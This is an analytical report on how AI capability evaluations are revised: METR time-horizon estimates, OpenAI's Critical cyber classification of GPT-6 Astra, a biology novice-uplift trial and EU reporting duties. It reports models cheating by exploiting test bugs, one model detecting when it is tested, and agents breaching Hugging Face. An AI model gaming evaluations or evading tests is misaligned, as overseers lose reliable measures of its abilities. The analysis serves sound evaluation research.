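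The adjustment for task lengths is meant to correct for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR found that about 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks METR rates longest are probably shorter on average than their ratings, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR used a method called SIMEX, which adds more random error to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to what it would be with no error. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain had no effect on the horizon in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others. In a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered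 recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

Leaving out the public tasks made one of the largest differences. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on those tasks, deliberately or not. Without them, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR found a more likely explanation for that pattern than the model having seen the answers. Most of the difference came from the tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in which the goal is to make something work better or faster. On one of them Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation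 in its own simple checks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. If its skill at this kind of work is real, 7 hours 11 minutes is too low. The check is more useful for showing how much a few tasks can change the result, since only five of the 228 are from RE-Bench.

METR noted that reasonable alternative analyses generally gave estimates inside the confidence interval, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But most of the alternatives also moved the estimate in the same direction. A reader who knows only the interval would assume the true value is about as likely to be higher as lower. The checks suggest that in March 2026 the strongest models' 50% horizons were probably somewhat too high and their 80% horizons too low.

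METR kept its published method. Fitting a new curve for each new problem would have made the series hard to follow, but the case for changing the method grows stronger as more models can complete the longest tasks in the suite.

METR also publishes its data and analysis code, which lets others try their own methods. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's.

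The flat stretch may also affect the estimated doubling times. Models crossed it between GPT-4o, with a time horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period may come from how the tasks are spaced rather than from faster improvement in the models. Correcting the regularisation or adding a few long tasks would not have removed the flat stretch, because it is a property of the task suite.

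### GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three estimates

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the largest uncertainty came from the scoring. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Besides the estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, METR calculated a third by leaving out the runs with cheating:

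| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them without cheating, which underestimates its horizon if it could have solved some of those tasks. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all, and makes the horizon partly a measure of how easy the tests are to cheat.

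Leaving out the runs assumes that the model was no more likely to cheat on hard tasks than on easy ones, so it is not a neutral compromise. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The model's rank also depends on the choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

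METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That was reasonable, but it means that METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion. Some of the evidence was private, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on it. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

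GPT-5.6 Sol may not have been the first model whose score depended on whether cheating was allowed. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. The article is weak evidence because it is partly AI-generated. If its figures are right, the ratio between the two scores rose from about 2 for GPT-5.4 to more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol within a few months.

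METR suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat. It could therefore clarify the instructions and rerun the tests, which would give a new result by a new method. It could also reconsider individual runs and re-score them, which would revise the existing result without new testing. Both are possible only if the record keeps the runs and the rule METR applied to each.

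### What METR keeps on record

METR's web page of current estimates has a dated log of updates going back to March 2025. The page keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, so a reader can still find out what METR believed about GPT-5 in late 2025. METR also makes the underlying data and code public. None of the other evaluators described so far offers as much.

METR's rule is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. The rule does not let METR withhold a result because it is inconvenient, but it does let METR leave out models it cannot measure well, which are increasingly the strongest ones. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In September 2026, the log had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose three estimates appeared only in a separate report, so a trend drawn through the models on the chart would omit it.

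The log has no entry for the release of version 1.1, the largest revision in the series, although the page links to the announcement. In the 3 March entry, METR mentions a regularisation mistake that affected the measurements but gives no values and does not name the models involved. METR also kept the label "1.1" after the correction, so the label covers two sets of numbers. The horizon for Opus 4.5, for example, is 320 minutes in one set and about 294 in the other, and readers need the date of each figure to understand the difference.

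Some figures changed without a new version at all. All the values in this table come from METR or its data.

| Model | Published 50% horizons, in minutes |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 110 (2025 paper); 94 (version 1.0, as listed in January 2026); 121 (version 1.1) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 (November 2025 report); 173 (version 1.0, as listed in January 2026) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (version 1.0); 320 (version 1.1, January); about 294 (version 1.1, after 3 March) |

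The first two figures for o3 and both figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from the original suite of 170 tasks. Re-scored runs or small changes to the analysis could explain the differences, but METR gives no reason in the log or the January announcement. The differences are well within the margin of error, but they would puzzle anyone trying to reproduce an old result, and a one-line log entry would have prevented that confusion.

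METR's GPT-5 example on the page also uses an outdated value, the version 1.0 horizon estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. The page presents version 1.1 as the current series, and under that version METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

### The November 2026 update

METR knew by early 2026 that version 1.1 would not last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved almost all of it. In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, and that was still the latest entry in the log when Metavert read the page on 6 October.

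On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the next update, with new results for public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR had added tasks that take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

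On the tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are less certain than METR's own. A working week is about 40 hours, more than twice the limit of what METR considered measurable in May.

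Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of one week therefore applies to work that a program or a clear standard can check, and is little evidence of how long a model could be left to choose its own research direction.

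Newsroom America's coverage of the update confuses two versions of the estimate. It describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but that chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling every seven months. The four-month figure came later, from newer models, different tasks and a trend that starts in 2023 or 2024. The error makes the change from the original chart to 3.6 months look like a slight acceleration instead of a doubling of the pace.

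A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is shorter than the 131 days METR estimated in January for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it estimated for models since 2024, so whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down depends on the starting year. The tasks have also changed again, so neither comparison is sound. To find out whether the pace changed, METR would have to fit both suites' results for the same models over the same period, as it did for o3 and two other models in January.

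## GPT-6 Astra: a risk classification changed within a month

METR's revisions changed numerical scores. Developers use such scores to assign models to a few risk levels under their safety policies, and a model's level can change even when no published score does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical.

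### From test scores to a risk level

OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs extra safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

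1. It can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Neither condition is a test score, so someone has to judge whether the scores show that a model meets it. In biology OpenAI makes the link more explicit by giving each test an "indicative threshold", often based on how well experts do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results for the High level:

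| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it also counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. That rule alone moves Astra's tacit knowledge score from 17 points below the threshold to 10 points above it. With three of the four results above their thresholds, OpenAI treated Astra as High. It suspects that two of those three tests are saturated and is considering retiring them.

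For cybersecurity, the card reports benchmark results and expert assessments but doesn't define a score that would put a model at Critical. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

### What OpenAI added between August and September

OpenAI's 7 August statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), refers to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments, but gives no scores and names no tests. OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

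OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical classification on 1 September, citing more evidence and additional evaluations. The system card followed on 3 September with fuller results, including those from tests by the security company Irregular.

| Test | Astra's result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 100% | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
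| OpenAI's own version, with newer V8 flaws | 31.5%; also found two zero-days | Only 20 flaws |
| A widely used browser | Working exploit after 29 hours | The first target lacked some standard protections |
| An operating-system kernel | Working exploit within 12 hours | The attacker must already have a user account |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | No success on fully hardened targets |

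The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it exploited a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI had also changed the scoring since its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised results slightly. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, scored 81.7% on ExploitBench but at most 5.5% on the newer flaws. The two tests score partial progress differently, but a gap that large suggests that the older test overstates what models can do with unfamiliar flaws.

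The browser and kernel tests bear most directly on the first condition. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as subagents. The 1 September post described the browser as hardened, and only the system card disclosed that the first exploit worked on a build without some production protections. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours, so the correction did not overturn the result.

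In Irregular's tests, by contrast, Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, which may explain some of the difference from OpenAI's results. OpenAI published Irregular's findings but did not explain how it weighed them against its own.

The first condition also refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI described only one browser and one kernel. Placing Astra at Critical was a reasonable judgement, but it required extrapolating from those two targets. AISI's December result on its Zero Energy range later gave the classification some support, though the range's faulty router settings weaken that support.

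### What OpenAI did not publish

Neither announcement identifies the checkpoint that OpenAI tested, nor does the cyber section of the system card. The company had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks that summer, then continued smaller-scale work. Its reference to "additional evaluations" suggests that it learned more about the same model, but outsiders cannot confirm this without checkpoint labels. If the August and September tests used different checkpoints, part of the change in classification may reflect a change in the model.

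The August scores are missing too, so readers cannot compare them with the September results. OpenAI also withheld the names of the browser and operating system, their detailed configurations, and how the exploits work, because the flaws might remain unpatched. That is a sound reason to withhold those details, but not checkpoint labels or summary scores. The card also omits the number of targets the experts tried, which would help readers judge how often Astra failed.

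The card has a dated change log, which listed no changes to cyber results as of 29 September. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. The log gives this reason but not the old scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page published on release day, preserves the card's original summary. OpenAI has since added a sentence to the summary in the card about how far the alignment tests can be trusted when a model recognises that it is being tested.

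### Safeguards and access

After the August statement, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions in all agent work, including training. OpenAI took these measures partly in response to an incident in which agents running on another of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

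OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse more attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. On one set of these attempts, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced cyber work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders.

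In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards for ordinary users and 92% with approved access under Daybreak Blue. The benchmark results in OpenAI's September announcement came from the less restricted version. A Critical classification therefore describes what the underlying model can do, while ordinary users get far less help.

### Classifying a model before the evidence is in

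OpenAI had raised classifications as a precaution before. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It had already begun planning as though each new model could reach High in that field.

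Under a precautionary classification, a model gets extra safeguards before tests have established that it needs them. If a developer instead classifies a model strictly by its first score, and better elicitation later raises that score above the threshold, the model will have been in use without the extra safeguards in the meantime. If the safeguards were in place from the start, the revision changes only the record. Early safeguards also cover cases where attackers discover better elicitation methods and never publish them.

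The allowance covers revisions only up to the next threshold. Safeguards for High are not sufficient if a model is reclassified as Critical, which requires controls during development. When OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, it had to pause work and add controls to a model that its staff were already using.

### Margins and re-testing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each allowed for the possibility that a low score understates what a model can do, but in different ways. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds among the changes that could reveal more. It does not subtract a numerical margin from its thresholds. Astra scored 0.528 on a biology test that involves predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, which OpenAI counted as below the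 indicative Critical threshold of 0.600. On some of the other Critical-level tests, OpenAI also ran a version of Astra trained not to refuse and reported the better result. This reduces part of the elicitation gap but adds no margin for methods nobody has tried.

Google DeepMind does leave the safety buffer that Shah and colleagues described. Anthropic used a precautionary classification in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

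Earlier versions of all three policies also set triggers for re-testing, based partly on effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. All three companies have since replaced those documents, so these numbers are not a guide to current requirements.

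A compute trigger detects that a developer has built a stronger model, but it misses cases where testers raise a finished model's measured ability by finding a better scaffold. A time limit can prompt a retest of the same checkpoint.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises protections by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. After Astra's release, OpenAI promised further jailbreak testing, monitoring and a round-the-clock response to newly reported attacks. The system card gives no date for repeating the capability tests on Astra itself.

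The thresholds may change as well. OpenAI expects to adjust its new biology thresholds as it learns more, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework. If a new version defines Critical differently, a later model with the same abilities as Astra could receive a different classification. That would resemble a structural revision in economic data, and readers would need to know which version of the framework applied to each model to recognise it.

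### How likely is a 35% score to cross a 50% threshold?

A record of past revisions could replace a rough margin with an estimate. In this invented example, a developer requires stronger safeguards at a 50% success rate, and a new model's first result is 35%. The model crosses the threshold if the revised result is at least 15 percentage points higher. The developer has kept the first and revised results for 20 earlier models. The revisions, in percentage points, were:

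−4, −2, 0, 0, +1, +2, +3, +3, +5, +6, +7, +8, +9, +11, +12, +14, +16, +19, +24, +31.

The average revision is about +8 points, which would take the model to 43%, still below the threshold. But four of the 20 revisions were 15 points or more, enough to cross it, so the estimated chance of crossing is 20%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 8% to 42%.

The estimate also depends on which earlier models are included. A model that starts at 2% may have little chance of gaining 15 points, and one that starts at 95% cannot do so. Suppose eight of the earlier models had first results between 25% and 45%, and their revisions were 0, +3, +6, +8, +14, +16, +19 and +31. Three of those eight, or 38%, would have crossed the threshold. This narrower group is more relevant but even smaller, so the developer should report both estimates.

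Whether 20% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of crossing, C the cost of safeguards that prove unnecessary, and L the loss from leaving out safeguards that prove necessary. Acting is worthwhile if:

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L).

If L is nine times C, the developer should act whenever p exceeds 10%. It should therefore add the safeguards now, even though the model will most likely stay below the threshold. In the same record, only two of the 20 revisions were 20 points or more, so a first score of 30% has an estimated 10% chance of reaching 50%. Under this rule, the developer would act on any first score above 30%, which gives a margin of 20 points.

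Real evaluators do not yet have a record like this. METR raised GPT-4's score by 8 points in 2024, and Project Zero's score for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tests was 95 points above Meta's, but those tests differ too much to pool. A record could also exaggerate the usual revision if developers mainly re-test models they suspect of scoring too low, or understate it by omitting improvements that attackers find later.

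### The cost of leaving the question open

A precautionary classification can be hard to end. In September 2026, 14 months after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI was still placing its newest model at High in biology "precautionarily", though it noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. A classification can also become uninformative if a developer applies it to most of its models. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, as High in cybersecurity, although Luna solved none of the tasks based on recent V8 flaws.

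In the meantime, Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse, even in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When that happens through OpenAI's API, the task stops. The company's new monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing required for training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

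The main reply is that a developer can undo these burdens more easily than the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI can relax a filter or approve more defenders within days, but it cannot undo the damage once someone has used an exploit. Programmes such as Daybreak Blue also let it keep the general restriction while reducing the burden on people with a legitimate need.

That reply justifies acting early, but not leaving the classification open indefinitely. A developer that adopts a precaution should also name the evidence that would settle the question and set a review date. OpenAI gathered enough cyber evidence to reach a decision on Astra in 25 days. Biological evidence takes longer to gather because the most informative kind comes from trials with people in laboratories, and developers may release several new models before such a trial is finished.

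## A biology laboratory trial whose models were replaced before it was published

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks related to producing a virus, about half of them with help from AI models. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial to measure uplift, or how much the models helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported the results on 18 February 2026. Its references include system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released since the trial ended.

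Measuring uplift from a new model takes another trial with new participants, whereas an evaluator can run an old benchmark on a new model within days. This result therefore still describes the models of mid-2025.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 77 people in the first group could use AI models and the internet, while the 76 in the second could use only the internet. The first group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

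Staff set goals but gave no technical instructions. The trial had five tasks, all using materials chosen to be safe. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The primary endpoint, the main outcome Hong and colleagues had specified in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Participants who dropped out counted as not completing them.

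Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI companies), each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

### What the result allows and excludes

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. Each ratio in this table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

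| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells (one core task) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| All three core tasks, Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical single task, Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

There were so few successes that two more in the group with models would have raised the first ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

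Hong and colleagues therefore added a Bayesian analysis that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

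For a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone, that interval runs from about 15% to 52%. It is consistent with models slightly hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their success rate. A threefold improvement is unlikely if the task resembles the five in the trial. The primary endpoint's interval also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence because it is for the whole sequence.

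The trial contradicts earlier expectations more clearly in percentage points than in ratios. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a gap of about 22 points. A survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a gap of about 15 points. The trial's 95% interval for the gap runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes both. The trial does not exclude the corresponding ratios of 2.1 and 2.3. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

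There were also signs that the models helped modestly. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. It is therefore fair to say that the trial found no significant difference in the primary endpoint, but not that the models had no effect.

### Why nobody can simply run it again

Giving the same people a newer model would not repeat the trial, because they learned from taking part in it. The trial admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and anyone who attended every session spent 156 hours in the laboratory.

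The mix of models used in the trial is also hard to reproduce. Participants switched freely among several products, and new models arrived during the trial. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. (A figure caption in the paper puts GPT-5's arrival in week 5, but 7 August was in week 7.) The trial therefore measured help from a changing set of models rather than a single checkpoint. Reproducing that set would require the developers to supply the same versions again with the classifiers off, and they may have withdrawn some of them, as Google did with Gemini 1.0.

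Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in a note for METR (2026). The trial also took four people more than a year. Building a biology benchmark can cost as much, and Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. But running an existing benchmark on another model costs little, whereas repeating the trial requires a new group of novices and another eight weeks.

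The closest substitute for a bridging run would be a new trial with three groups, one using only the internet, one using the mid-2025 models and one using the newest models. If the old models were unavailable, the internet-only group could still link the two trials, since a similar completion rate would suggest similar participants and tasks. This comparison would be imprecise, because the first internet-only group's 5 successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%.

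### Re-analysis and re-measurement

Researchers can still re-analyse the trial by applying different statistics to its records or coding its outcomes differently. The result is a revision, because it concerns the same people and models. Re-measurement means collecting new data, so a second trial would produce a separate estimate even if it copied every detail of the first.

Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original value after the sessions had ended. They also replaced their registered statistical test with one better suited to small counts. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour a particular result. The paper reports both changes, so readers can compare the analysis with the original plan.

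The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND released a larger re-analysis in November 2026. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a core task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting the practical work.

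In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the difficulty lay in manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Others had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. The new coding was based on each person's last attempt, in which only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked.

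The success rate for the practical work therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The primary endpoint does not change, because the same people completed the sequence, but wrong advice from the models now explains part of the low completion rate.

This matters for newer models because developers can improve a model's advice more easily than a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If good advice had put all 60 people who requested materials on a workable path, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of their whole group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who avoided the errors may also have been better at the practical work.

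Others would need access to the records to do the same. Hong and colleagues published their registered plans and analysis code, but their data statement lists no participant data, transcripts or notebooks. The records clearly survive, since SecureBio and RAND used them, but both organisations had already helped with the trial. An outsider can recalculate the main ratio from the published counts but cannot recode an outcome without the notebooks. Publishing the records openly may be unwise, as the transcripts could contain hazardous advice or personal details. Supervised access for independent researchers would avoid most of that risk.

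### What an old null result is still worth

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later results. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do with the internet alone. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, they can compare it with this one. Righetti writes in the METR note that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

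The trial also showed that a model can score well on benchmarks without giving much practical help. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A computer-based study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, also from February 2026, found that novices with models outperformed an internet-only group and, on several benchmarks, trained experts. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the two studies as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this risk empirically.

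Novices did not get everything they could from the models, even when working at a computer. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28% and experts 22%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A higher benchmark score for a 2026 model therefore does not by itself establish that novices can now do the laboratory work.

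The case against relying on the trial is that both the models and their users have improved since 2025. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better advice could change the result even if the participants were no more skilled. The trial may have understated what even the 2025 models could do, because 40% of the participants given them never uploaded an image, and images can help diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, since it supplied the laboratory and the materials.

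The baseline and the warning about benchmarks remain useful, but the estimate of uplift is now mostly of historical interest. Its upper limit of 2.62 accounts for chance in a sample of 153 people but not for better models, so it cannot serve as a ceiling on what AI adds today.

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by late November 2026. Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, mostly had ten or fewer participants or were brief, so they provide no series of human results to compare across system cards. Developers can more easily repeat tests that need no participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attempts a simulated laboratory workflow alone. OpenAI could run this test on every new model, but it does not measure what a novice could do in a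 real laboratory.

Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. This trial was published almost six months after its last session. If every trial took that long to publish, the newest published one would always have ended between six and twelve months earlier. Righetti accepts such delays only where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

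### How to cite the trial

The trial's publication date makes its results look more recent than they are. Hindustan Times describes it as a study published in February and concludes that models "still have some way to go" as laboratory assistants. The article reports the counts correctly, but its present-tense conclusion reads as a claim about 2026 models, while the trial tested models from mid-2025. The *Frontier Lag* audit examines the same problem across academic papers.

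A citation should give the dates of the sessions, the models, the users and the size of the uncertainty. For example:

Between June and August 2025, novices in a laboratory trial had access to the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. They completed a three-task laboratory sequence about as often (4 of 77) as novices with only the internet (5 of 76). The trial was too small to rule out that the models had doubled the success rate, and it tested no model released after August 2025.

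Anyone who cites the 41% figure should attribute it to the November 2026 recoding and say that it applies to the practical part of one task. Otherwise a reader could mistake it for the result of a new trial in which models had become far more helpful.

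## What rules and reporting standards ask evaluators to record and update

Hong and colleagues reported when their biology trial ran and which models it used, so readers can work out how old its result is. No general rule required them to report this. Companies that develop the most advanced models face more formal expectations, including those in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

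The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the duties on dangerous capabilities. They apply to companies whose models pose "systemic risk". Under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose such a risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### What a Model Report contains

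Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It also compares the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human results where that makes sense. It attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

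A report that met these requirements would answer many of the questions the cases above leave open. For example, its comparison across settings could include results at several token budgets, and its description of the scoring would have to cover how evaluators treated cheating.

The company must also explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can hardly judge that accuracy without knowing how much its earlier results changed after publication, so the requirement is a good reason to keep old values, although the Code does not state this.

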